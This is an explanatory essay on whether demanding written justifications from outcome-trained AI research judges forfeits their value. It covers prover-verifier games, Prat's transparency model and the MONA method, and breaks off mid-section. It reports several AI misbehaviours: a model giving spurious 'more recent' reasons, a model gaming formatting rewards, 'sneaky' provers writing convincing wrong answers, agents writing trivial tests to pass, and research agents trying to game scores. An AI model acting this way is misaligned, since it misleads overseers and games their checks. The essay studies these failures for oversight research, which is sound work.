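# Does requiring AI researchers to justify their proposals forfeit what outcome training gains?

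## Outcome-trained research judgment and the demand for reasons

Outcome-trained research judgment is a model's ability to rank research directions, learned from records of how earlier research turned out. A research direction is a question or method chosen for study before anyone knows the results. The records can include experimental results, citations or publications, but not rules for good research or experts' approval of the model's choices. A model trained this way can choose good directions without being able to explain its choices well, and the people who fund research usually want an explanation. This has led to a dispute over whether AI systems that do or direct research would lose the benefits of outcome training if they had to justify every proposal to a reviewer's satisfaction.

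Suppose a laboratory has money for one project, and a model with a good record ranks twenty candidates. The top-ranked project comes with a short written case that none of the three reviewers finds convincing. The laboratory has to decide whether to fund the project anyway.

The laboratory is invented, but models like this exist. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small language model to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI methods. One version picked the winner in 71% of pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner both before and after the two ideas swapped places, so random guessing would get about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training, got 61%. But the trained version's reasons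 deteriorated during training. It often preferred an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

A reviewer would be right to dismiss that reason, but not necessarily the pick. Recency can hardly have driven most of the choices, because the model was right 73% of the time when the older idea had won and 76% of the time when the newer one had. It was relying on something other than its stated reason, so that reason doesn't help reviewers judge the pick.

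### How a model learns from outcomes

Mule and colleagues built their training data from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They traced the entries back to the papers that introduced the methods, and a language model described each idea without results, names or dates. They then paired ideas from the same leaderboard and labeled the one that had scored higher, which gave 11,488 pairs.

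During reinforcement learning, the model reads the research goal and the two descriptions, writes some reasoning and names a winner. It does this four times per pair. Naming the right idea earns 3 points, naming the wrong one loses 3, and formatting adds or removes up to 1 more. Training then shifts the model toward the attempts that scored above the average of the four. Because nobody grades the reasoning, training makes whatever text came before a right answer more likely, even if the reasoning is unsound.

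*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same method with citations. A model is given two papers from the same field and year, and receives a reward of 1 for picking the one with significantly more citations and 0 otherwise. This model then serves as the judge in training a second model that proposes ideas. The proposer writes several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compares each with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The proposals can therefore take on any quality the judge favours, including qualities nobody can put into words.

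The alternative is to train a model on what experts think of ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent preprints. A model that Evans trained on these ratings matched scientists' judgments better than leading general models did. But the scientists favoured ideas resembling their own, and they valued an idea's probability of being true more than its novelty. A model that learns to match their judgments will tend to pick up those preferences too.

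Expert approval can be a poor guide to which research ideas work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took their labels from published experiments and tested their trained system against panels of five researchers in the relevant area on 45 pairs of ideas. The system judged 29 pairs correctly (64.4%), while the panels' majority votes were correct on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the margin is uncertain. Still, the panels did about as well as chance, so a model that learned only to agree with them would have learned little about which of those ideas worked.

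Each outcome label is only a measurable stand-in for research value. A benchmark score leaves out whatever the benchmark doesn't test. Citations partly reflect other researchers' opinions, and they arrive late. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores models by how closely their proposals match what the same research communities went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody else had counts as a miss. How much outcome training differs from training on approval therefore depends on which outcome labels the trainers used.

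The difference matters most for non-obvious bets, which are directions that informed reviewers would rate poorly beforehand but that have high expected value. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Rahaman (2026) searches for closely related directions, which make sense given the literature but which no existing community of researchers is placed to propose. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers call "alien", closed 75% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had closed 23% after tuning earlier methods for seven days.

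Those agents were not outcome-trained judges. They could run an experiment and get a score, at about $22 per agent-hour, so nobody had to be persuaded of an idea before trying it. The demand for reasons matters when experiments are expensive.

### What counts as giving a reason

People have reasons beyond habit to demand justification. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same experiment, warns that models' ideas could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people struggle to catch. Anthropic's agents had already tried to game the scoring. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how research with systematic errors that nobody detects could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI.

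An explanation requirement is a rule that a research direction may go ahead only if a reviewer accepts its written justification. The reviewer, a human or a weaker model, reads the justification before the work gets funding or starts. In practice, the rule can be weaker, requiring only that a reason be stated, or stronger, requiring that the reviewer be able to check the reason.

Stating a reason is easy. Mule and colleagues' training scheme gave the model formatting points for marking off a place for its reasoning, whatever it wrote there. In one run, the model stopped reasoning, cut its output to nine tokens (words or word fragments) and still received the points. After the researchers penalised short responses, the model began repeating three or four sentences before it answered.

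Requiring a reviewer to accept the justification is a stricter demand, but acceptance depends on the reviewer as much as on the case. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a strong model (the prover) write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and another model, usually much smaller, score them (the verifier). In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover came to write convincing wrong answers, and the researchers ended a round of training once fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on the failures generally made it harder to fool, but the researchers did not find that the solutions became easier for humans to judge.

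Kirchner and colleagues give a two-condition definition of a reason that a reader can check. Here π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score for a solution z, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection.

- Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every x, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

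Soundness is the harder condition because it must hold even for provers that try to deceive the verifier. The prover-verifier game is a training method that aims to approximate it. The strong model earns reward for correct and convincing solutions when it plays a helpful role, and for convincing wrong ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

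Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, loosen completeness so that the verifier must accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover need not always be correct. That suits a judge of research, which will often be wrong. But the definition doesn't fully fit research, because a proposed direction isn't already right or wrong the way an arithmetic answer is, and even a good one can fail. A reviewer can check beforehand whether the stated reasons are true and whether they make success as likely as the justification claims. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to matter less where correct answers are hard to collect. They also point out that some judgments are hard to put into words. For example, people easily recognise a face but struggle to explain to anyone else why it belongs to that person.

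### Filter or training pressure

A laboratory can require reasons after the judge has made its choices or while the judge is still learning, and the effects differ.

A demand for reasons that is applied after training works as a filter. Reviewers strike out the directions whose justifications they reject, the laboratory funds the highest-ranked direction left, and the judge is unchanged. Let V(d) be the true expected value of direction d, let a be the judge's top pick, and let b be the highest-ranked direction that passes review. The loss from filtering is V(a) − V(b). This is zero if the top pick passes, and it can be negative, since the judge's ranking is only an estimate of V and the reviewers may have caught a mistake. The laboratory can roughly estimate the loss by funding a few of the rejected directions at random and observing the results.

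Training pressure makes explainability part of the reward. The judge might earn points for the right pick and more for a justification that a reviewer accepts. It then ranks directions higher if they are easy to argue for, before any reviewer sees the ranking. Reviewers may have no list of rejected bets to sample from, because the judge no longer proposes the ones that are hard to defend. The judge may also just get better at arguing. Kirchner and colleagues warn that optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning could limit its performance and make it more likely to hide its intent.

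A filter can become training pressure over time. If the laboratory retrains the judge on the laboratory's own results, it will have outcomes only for directions that passed review. The judge's later training data will then contain few unexplained successes, even if some of the rejected directions would have succeeded.

### Legibility and its price

Legibility is how well a less capable reader can use an output and its supporting reasons to tell whether the output is right. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish it from explainability, which is an account of how the model reasoned, correctly or not. They compare legible outputs to written court opinions, which can support a ruling without recording how the court reached it.

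A justification that others can check may not describe how someone made a choice, and an honest description of the choice may not help others check it. A mathematician may guess a theorem and find the proof a month later. Others can use the proof to check the theorem, but it contains nothing about how the mathematician made the guess. A model might truthfully report that a proposal resembles forty past successes in some way it cannot name, which would be of little use to a reviewer. The "more recent" justification neither helps a reviewer check the proposal nor honestly describes how the choice was made.

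Requiring an explanation is mostly meant to make a proposal understandable to reviewers, so the reasons given need not be the ones that led the model to propose it. This is convenient because someone else could write them. But it is less reassuring to a reviewer who worries about the model's motives, since the model may have chosen a research direction for some other purpose even when the case for it is sound.

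The legibility tax is the performance lost when a system must be legible as well as right, compared with one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues use the term for the gap they found in mathematics, which Kim and Lee put at 60% accuracy against 80%. They credit the idea to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), although the phrase "legibility tax" never appears in that post. (Leike is also one of the authors of the mathematics paper.) An alignment tax is any extra cost of aligning an AI system, and Leike divides such costs into three:

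- Performance taxes: the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned one would.
- Development taxes: the researcher time, computing and human feedback that go into aligning the model.
- Time-to-deployment taxes: the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to use.

The legibility tax is a performance tax. Reviewing justifications also takes staff time and delays projects, and these burdens resemble the other kinds of tax. But the dispute is about whether requiring justifications leads to worse research directions.

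Leike suggests measuring a performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. Always having to generate two answers and keep the better one is therefore a tax of 100%. This measure makes sense where another attempt may well produce an answer that is both right and readable. It may not work for research directions, because if the best bet is one that nobody can argue for, a laboratory could generate a thousand well-argued alternatives and still not find one as good.

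### Four views and three questions

People can take four broad positions on the requirement:

- It discards the best bets, because the directions that reviewers can't be talked into are the ones they most needed the model to find.
- The loss is real but worth accepting, for the sake of methods like the one in *MONA* (2025), where reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful leaves an agent no reason to learn opaque strategies.
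- Finding and explaining can be separated, as in the system of Kim and Lee, where a solver learns only to get the answer right and a separate translator puts its solution into a checkable form.
- Only high-stakes choices need an explanation, and cheap or reversible bets can go ahead on the judge's record.

Part of this is a disagreement about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster research. Much of the rest turns on three questions of fact:

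1. Does putting reasons into words make judgments of research ideas worse? If it does, even a demand that the judge merely state its reasons has a cost.
2. Do outcome-trained judges pick unusual ideas that reviewers would reject? A judge that mostly agrees with the reviewers gives a filter little of value to remove.
3. Does a written justification help people turn down bad directions? Unless it does, the main benefit claimed for the requirement is missing, however small the tax.

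## The view that demanding reasons discards the best bets

The case against requiring explanations starts from the premise that experts can't put into words everything they know about choosing research. A model trained on outcomes can learn some of what they leave out, and perhaps patterns that no expert has noticed. But reviewers accept reasons that fit what they already believe, so the research directions where the model's judgment most improves on theirs are the most likely to fail review.

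Reviewers can read every justification closely and still reject the best proposed direction, because the best argument anyone can write for it is weak.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The idea that experts know more than they can say goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how, and may ride well even with a completely wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought that expert recognition works the same way. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless until they have practised at the bedside. In each case the expert relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up. Attending to the clues themselves disrupts the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

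Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it. Anyone who judged the subjects by their explanations would have dismissed them, even though they anticipated the shocks well. Mule and colleagues' model was in a similar position when it picked the better idea but described it as "more recent".

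Scientists also rely on intuition to choose problems, and it often fails them. Polanyi didn't think these failures discredited intuition. In a remark that the audio journal Mars Hill Audio quotes, he pointed out that a way of guessing 10% better than average at roulette would be worth millions.

But Polanyi did not think tacit knowledge must stay tacit. Studies of movement can identify some elements of a skill, and taking a skill apart can deepen a person's understanding if they then put it back together. So a good choice may be explainable even if nobody has explained it yet. The argument against requiring reasons depends only on nobody having found the explanation by the time the laboratory has to decide.

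Some evidence suggests that training on records can capture judgments that experts haven't spelled out. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on short research pitches, each labelled with the prestige tier of the journal that published the work. The pitches left out methods, results, authors and journal names, and the training included no written criteria for what makes a good idea. In management research, the best of these models put 59.2% of new pitches in the correct tier out of four, compared with 25% for random guessing. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%, even though the researchers gave them criteria drawn from experts. The publication record seems to contain information that the criteria left out.

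The trained model also beat a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority votes scored 41.6%, excluding ties. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, since only about three of them rated each pitch.

But these labels record what editors accepted, so a model trained on them learns what a field's editors and reviewers collectively favour, including any dislike they have of odd ideas. Gong and colleagues therefore give good evidence that training can capture unstated judgment, but much weaker evidence that it will find directions reviewers would refuse. Finding those directions requires labels based on results, such as the benchmark scores that Mule and colleagues used.

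### Why the best picks might fail review

A justification has to start from something the reviewer already accepts. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi lists plausibility first among the standards scientists apply to a contribution, before scientific value and originality. He observes that the first two tend to enforce conformity, while the value scientists place on originality encourages dissent.

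Polanyi's example is a set of simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They appeared to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than the physics of the time allowed. When Polanyi asked other physicists about the results, they found no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. If physicists can dismiss a published experiment that they can't fault, a written argument for an experiment nobody has done will be even less likely to persuade them. Both *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) and *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describe evidence that grant review does put high-risk proposals at a disadvantage.

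The last step of the argument is that an explanation requirement gives reviewers a veto in exactly the cases where the outcome-trained judge could contribute something. If the judge and the reviewers favour the same direction, the judge adds nothing, so everything it contributes comes from the cases where they differ.

The judge's worst mistakes are in those cases too. Polanyi believed that the physicists had missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh. He accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but thought that "these risks have to be taken", because without that discipline cranks would swamp the journals. A good case may also persuade reviewers to accept a direction they would never have chosen themselves, so the view holds only if they would still disagree after hearing the best justification anyone can offer.

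### Experts who play safe

A demand for reasons could change which directions the judge proposes, as well as which proposals the reviewers turn down. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2005) worked out how something similar can happen to human experts. Bengt Holmström had shown that an employer who can tie pay to what they observe never loses by observing more. Prat found an exception where experts work for their reputation.

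In Prat's model, an expert chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The right action matches a hidden state of the world, which is also 0 or 1, and the expert has a private signal about it. Good experts get more accurate signals than bad ones. The model makes three assumptions that matter here:

- The expert cares only about the employer's opinion of their ability.
- Neither the expert nor the employer knows at the start whether this expert is good or bad.
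- The employer can't make pay depend on results.

Prat compares an employer who sees only whether the action succeeded with one who also sees which action the expert took.

In a worked example, half of all experts are good, and the two states are equally likely. A bad expert is equally likely to get signal 0 or signal 1 in either state. A good expert always gets signal 1 in state 1, but is equally likely to get either signal in state 0. Good experts therefore get signal 1 three-quarters of the time and bad experts half the time, so getting signal 1 is evidence that an expert is good.

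If the employer sees only success or failure, the expert does best by following the signal. Success raises the employer's belief that the expert is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for failure, but 1/3 follows from the example's numbers.) Following the signal leads to the right action with probability 5/8.

Now let the employer see the action as well, and suppose they expect the expert to follow the signal. The employer's belief that the expert is good will then be:

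| | State was 1 | State was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0, and in state 1 it looks much better. An expert who receives signal 0 will therefore choose 1 anyway, so the action is right only half the time. Once the employer realises this, they can learn nothing from the choice. Watching more closely therefore leads to worse decisions and leaves the employer with no way to tell good experts from bad ones.

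Seeing the expert's action does harm only when one signal is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If good experts got the wrong signal in state 0 at most a quarter of the time, instead of half, they would follow their signals even while the employer watched, and the employer would gain from watching. Prat also shows that conformity depends on how often the employer learns the result. An expert who ignores a signal to look clever will probably fail, and only the fear that the employer will see the failure deters them. Research results can take years to arrive, so playing safe is tempting for researchers.

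Prat mentions suggestive evidence from a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Mutual fund investors mostly choose by yearly returns, while pension fund investors first have managers explain their strategies. One explanation Lakonishok and colleagues offer is that the closer monitoring itself creates a problem. This fits Prat's prediction, though the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

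### Does a trained model behave like Prat's expert?

Prat's model mostly doesn't apply to an outcome-trained judge. Such a judge earns its reward by picking the direction that did better, and Prat rules out payment by results. It also has no reputation to protect unless its training gives it one. If a laboratory applies the explanation requirement only as a filter after training, the judge's reward never depends on review, so Prat's model gives it no reason to conform.

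Training that gives a judge points for justifications reviewers accept, by contrast, directly rewards the judge for agreeing with the reviewers. An earlier model by Canice Prendergast, which Prat discusses, fits this case better. In it, an employee investigates something for a boss and has some idea of what the boss already believes. If pay depends on the report, the employee shades it toward the boss's belief. The boss may do better to pay the same whatever the report says, which makes the report honest but leaves the employee making very little effort.

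Choosing which models to keep can also reintroduce a concern for reputation. In Prat's set-up, an employer decides whether to retain an expert or hire another, and laboratories make a similar decision about versions of a model. A laboratory that keeps whichever version most impresses its reviewers is selecting for conformity, even if it never rewarded any version for conforming. Prat's model also applies, almost unchanged, to a human researcher who must propose the judge's pick under their own name.

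The assumption that experts don't know their own ability matters less. In an earlier version of the model, Prat gave experts some information about their ability, and they conformed less, but the main results held.

Prat's employer can solve the problem by promising not to look at the expert's action, but a laboratory has to know what a research direction is before funding it. The nearest equivalent is a promise to fund the judge's top pick on the strength of the judge's record, whatever anyone thinks of the pick. That promise would be hard to keep. Reviewers who have a justification in front of them will want to use it, just as Prat's employer always gains by looking once the expert has acted.

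### How much a veto costs

A simple calculation roughly estimates what a laboratory loses when reviewers reject directions. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 directions and the laboratory funds the highest-scoring one. The directions' true values follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 with the scores. Values are measured in standard deviations above the average direction. A judge this accurate would pick the better of two random directions two times in three. Mule and colleagues' model did slightly better on its pairs, and Wen, Si and colleagues' system did slightly worse.

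If the correlation between a direction's score and its true value is r, the highest-scoring of n directions has an expected value of r × m(n), where m(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 directions m(n) is 3.24, so with r = 0.5 the top pick's expected value is 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. Its score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so half of its apparent lead is due to luck.

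The table shows how that figure changes under different kinds of review. The middle column adds a second source of information, and the last column shows the results if value is distributed much more unequally.

| Directions the laboratory can fund | Normal values, judge's score only | Normal values, score plus an informative justification | Pareto values, perfect score (share of expected best) |
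|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 100% |
| A random half | 1.52 | 1.92 | 63% |
| A random tenth | 1.25 | 1.59 | 22% |
| All except the ten ranked highest | 1.15 | 1.46 | 8% |

If the directions' values are normally distributed and the justifications carry no information, rejecting directions at random does little harm. Reviewers can reject 500 directions and lower the expected value of the laboratory's pick by only about 6%, because the 500 that remain nearly always include one with a score almost as high as the top score. Rejecting 900 lowers it by less than a quarter. But blocking just the ten directions that the judge ranks highest lowers it more than rejecting 900 at random. So the claim that reviewers discard the best bets is mainly about which directions they reject, and a low pass rate alone would be little evidence for it.

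The loss from filtering also depends on how many directions the judge ranks. In the invented laboratory the judge ranks only twenty, so a random filter that passes a tenth leaves two, and the expected value of the pick falls from 0.93 to 0.28.

A laboratory that can easily generate directions can make up for random rejections by generating more. If half of them pass, it can generate 2,000 and still have 1,000 to choose from. This doesn't work if reviewers always reject the judge's top 1%. With 10,000 directions and the top 100 blocked, the pick is worth 1.16, hardly more than before, whereas without the reviewers it would be worth 1.93.

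#### When a few directions matter most

The normal distribution may understate the value of the best research projects, since a handful can be worth more than all the others together. The last column uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, in which the chance that a direction is worth more than x is x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1. The average direction is worth 3, and the best of 1,000 has an expected value of about 268.

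Here, the expected value of the best direction grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the number of directions in the pool. Keeping a random half of the pool therefore preserves (1/2)^(2/3), or 63%, of that value, and keeping a random tenth preserves about 22%. If reviewers block the top ten directions, the laboratory gets about 8% of it. The best direction rarely has a near-equal substitute, so rejecting it is a large loss even when reviewers choose at random.

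These figures are the most favourable to the view, and they assume that the judge ranks the directions perfectly. No judge comes close to that. If a judge's scores were unrelated to value, no filter would lose anything, and real judges fall somewhere in between. The requirement therefore loses the most when value is very unequal and the judge is good at spotting the extreme cases, which is harder than ranking most pairs correctly.

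#### When the justification carries information

In the cases so far, the laboratory learns nothing about a direction's value from reading its justification. In the middle column, the justification instead lets reviewers give a second score, as accurate as the judge's and with independent errors, and the laboratory ranks directions by the average of the two.

A score that correlates 0.5 with value is equivalent to the true value plus an error with a variance of 3. Averaging two such scores halves the error variance to 1.5, which raises the correlation to 1/√2.5, or 0.63, and the expected value of the pick from 1.62 to 2.05. If the laboratory picks from only a random tenth of the directions, the expected value is 1.59, just below the 1.62 that the judge alone achieves on all of them. The laboratory therefore gains if more than about 12% of directions pass.

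Assuming independent errors is a strong assumption, particularly if the same model produces both the score and the justification. If the two sets of errors correlate at 0.5, the figures drop to 1.80 for the full pool and 1.39 for a random tenth. If the errors are identical, the justification adds nothing.

Opponents of the requirement still have a point, because the reviewers' veto shrinks the pool, and a laboratory can get the information in the justifications without a veto. The laboratory could ask for a justification with every direction, adjust its ranking in response, and fund the top one whether or not anyone found the case convincing. This policy gives 2.05, the best figure in the column.

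But reviewers with useful information wouldn't reject at random. Suppose they pass only the tenth of directions with the best second scores, and the laboratory funds whichever of those the judge ranks highest. The chosen direction is worth about 1.9. Even an explanation requirement this strict, which rejects nine directions in ten, beats the judge working alone. With normally distributed values, the view holds only if justifications are uninformative or reviewers are especially hostile to the judge's favourites. Experiments are needed to test whether either is true.

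### Results that need no explanation

Reasons matter less when people can easily check a result without understanding where it came from. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it on November 20, 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

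Hardly anyone could have read a prose version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Checking a significant proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified this one after a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

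They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Checking the validity of the whole proof took one independent checker only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

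A proof checker comes very close to meeting Kirchner and colleagues' soundness condition, which is that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a wrong answer. People only had to understand the statement of the hypothesis, which takes a few lines of code. If the communities had insisted on understanding the proof before accepting it, they would have delayed a correct result by months or longer.

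Expert expectations would also have been a poor guide to funding. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of the year. A reviewer who shared those expectations could reasonably have refused to fund the attempt.

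But the computer checked a finished proof, and that check couldn't have shown in advance that the attempt was worth making. There may have been a good justification for making it. In the note, Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which had already settled a similar question about curves over finite fields. A number theorist could have weighed that analogy before the work began. So the example supports accepting results without an explanation much more strongly than it supports funding research directions without one.

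Easy checking limits the damage from a bad choice. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. If the attempt had failed, it would have wasted some weeks of work and computing, but nobody would have believed a false theorem. A laboratory in that position can reasonably back a hunch it doesn't understand, as long as the attempts don't take too much time or computing.

Some people think even this concedes too much. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. Anyone who wants to extend a proof's argument to other problems does need to understand it, but they can work to understand it after the result is established, as mathematicians are now doing. De Toffoli and Duede's objection therefore doesn't justify demanding an explanation before the work starts.

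Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Gong and colleagues note that AI has advanced fastest in scientific fields where something can check the output, such as proofs, code and protein structures. In mathematics, people can write down exactly what would count as success before they begin, but nobody can do that for a claim that a drug is safe or that a training method makes a model honest. Researchers have to test such claims on samples, with measurements that may be wrong, and a second team checking the result may have to pay for the whole experiment again.

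A score that is easy to obtain doesn't solve the problem unless it is also hard to game, and Anthropic's research agents tried to game theirs. Even in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. A laboratory that funds a direction without a justification relies on the results to reveal a bad choice. In research where errors can go unnoticed for years, it may have neither a reason to trust the choice nor a result that would correct it.

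## The view that the loss is real but worth accepting

A laboratory that can't count on results to expose a bad choice may prefer to fund only the research directions its reviewers understand. People who hold this view accept that reviewers will turn down some excellent research, because they think bad directions that nobody notices would do more harm.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), around this trade. It applies to AI agents of any kind, not only ones that do research. The researchers expect it to stop agents from learning strategies that people can't understand, both harmful ones and very good ones. They argue that whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much is at stake with each kind of strategy and how likely training is to find it.

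The MONA paper's example of a good strategy is the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it, because no human overseer would have seen its point beforehand.

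But the rules of Go settle who has won, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Most rewards are only proxies for what people want. When an agent earns a high reward by a strategy nobody understands, it may have discovered something, or it may have found a way to earn the reward without doing what people want. The DeepMind researchers don't think people can generally tell which has happened, or even notice that both are possible.

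### One step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the agent's designers would reject if they understood it. Sometimes a single action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions, each necessary but none sufficient alone. An agent might first disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have detected. MONA targets only the multi-step kind, which is harder to spot because early actions can undermine the checks on later ones.

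Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans by giving early actions credit for later rewards. At step i, in state s_i, it favours the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ]

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E is the expected value. MONA replaces the whole sum with an overseer's estimate, so training favours the action that maximises

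r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is any immediate reward, and r_A is approval, which is the overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then works like this:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. The overseer scores how useful the step looks for what remains to be done, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. Training adjusts the agent on that score and any immediate reward, and gives the step no credit for anything the agent earns later.
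4. The agent takes its next step, and the overseer scores it in the same way.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the value of each step. It gains nothing by setting up an opportunity that the overseer doesn't know about. But the researchers acknowledge, in their own analysis of its incentives, that it still gains by making its current step look better than it is.

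How much performance this sacrifices depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval reflects the true value of each step. If approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from that point on, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert would. In research, that second guarantee is weak if the experts do no better than chance, like the panels in Wen, Si and colleagues' test.

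### What approval may depend on

The overseer may ask the agent to explain why a step is a good idea before scoring it. Approval can also come from human ratings, another AI model, a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes), or an entire research project on the likely consequences. All of these methods estimate the value of a step beforehand.

MONA rules out approval derived from results. Developers can score individual steps automatically by having an agent finish the task many times from a given step and averaging how well those attempts went. A step then scores well if it leads to high reward by any route, including routes nobody understands, which brings back the incentive MONA was meant to remove. An explanation may be wrong or misleading, but an overseer who relies on it can approve only what they find convincing at the time.

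Applied strictly to the choice of research directions, the method would rule out outcome training, since it would reward an agent for how promising a direction looked rather than how well it worked. But the danger that justifies the ban is smaller for some outcome-trained judges than for others. A judge that learns from finished research makes one choice between two old ideas, and its answer can't change how those experiments turned out, so it has no later reward to set up. The danger appears when one system both chooses a direction and carries out the work, or when a laboratory keeps retraining the judge on projects that the judge selected, because such a system could learn to favour questions on which impressive scores are easy to get.

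A laboratory might also use an outcome-trained judge as the overseer, so that its predictions serve as approval for another agent. The DeepMind researchers allow overseers to delegate to a more powerful predictor, but they warn that accurate predictions could raise approval for cheating. Traders in a market, for example, might notice that an agent was cheating, correctly forecast a high score, and push up its approval without telling anyone why. A judge trained on citations could likewise approve of whatever attracts citations, including plans that no person understands.

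Unlike an explanation requirement, MONA lets the overseer approve a step on a hunch that it is good, without a written reason. The MONA paper notes that letting agents explain themselves makes single-step reward hacking more likely. But MONA is stricter in another respect, because it applies pressure during training instead of only filtering proposals afterwards.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

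In the first setting, Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem described in words. It wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another Gemini model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct but, by design, not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward according to the share of these tests it passed.

Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. Over ten training runs for each method, these agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good-quality tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agents also tried out trivial tests during training, but they got no credit when their code then passed those tests easily.

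The set-up was somewhat artificial. Because Gemini was already good at problems like these, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

#### Loans and hidden reasons

The second setting most closely resembles a requirement to give reasons. An agent read an invented loan application, summarised the relevant factors, and then approved or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A monitor read each summary and penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, even an indirect one.

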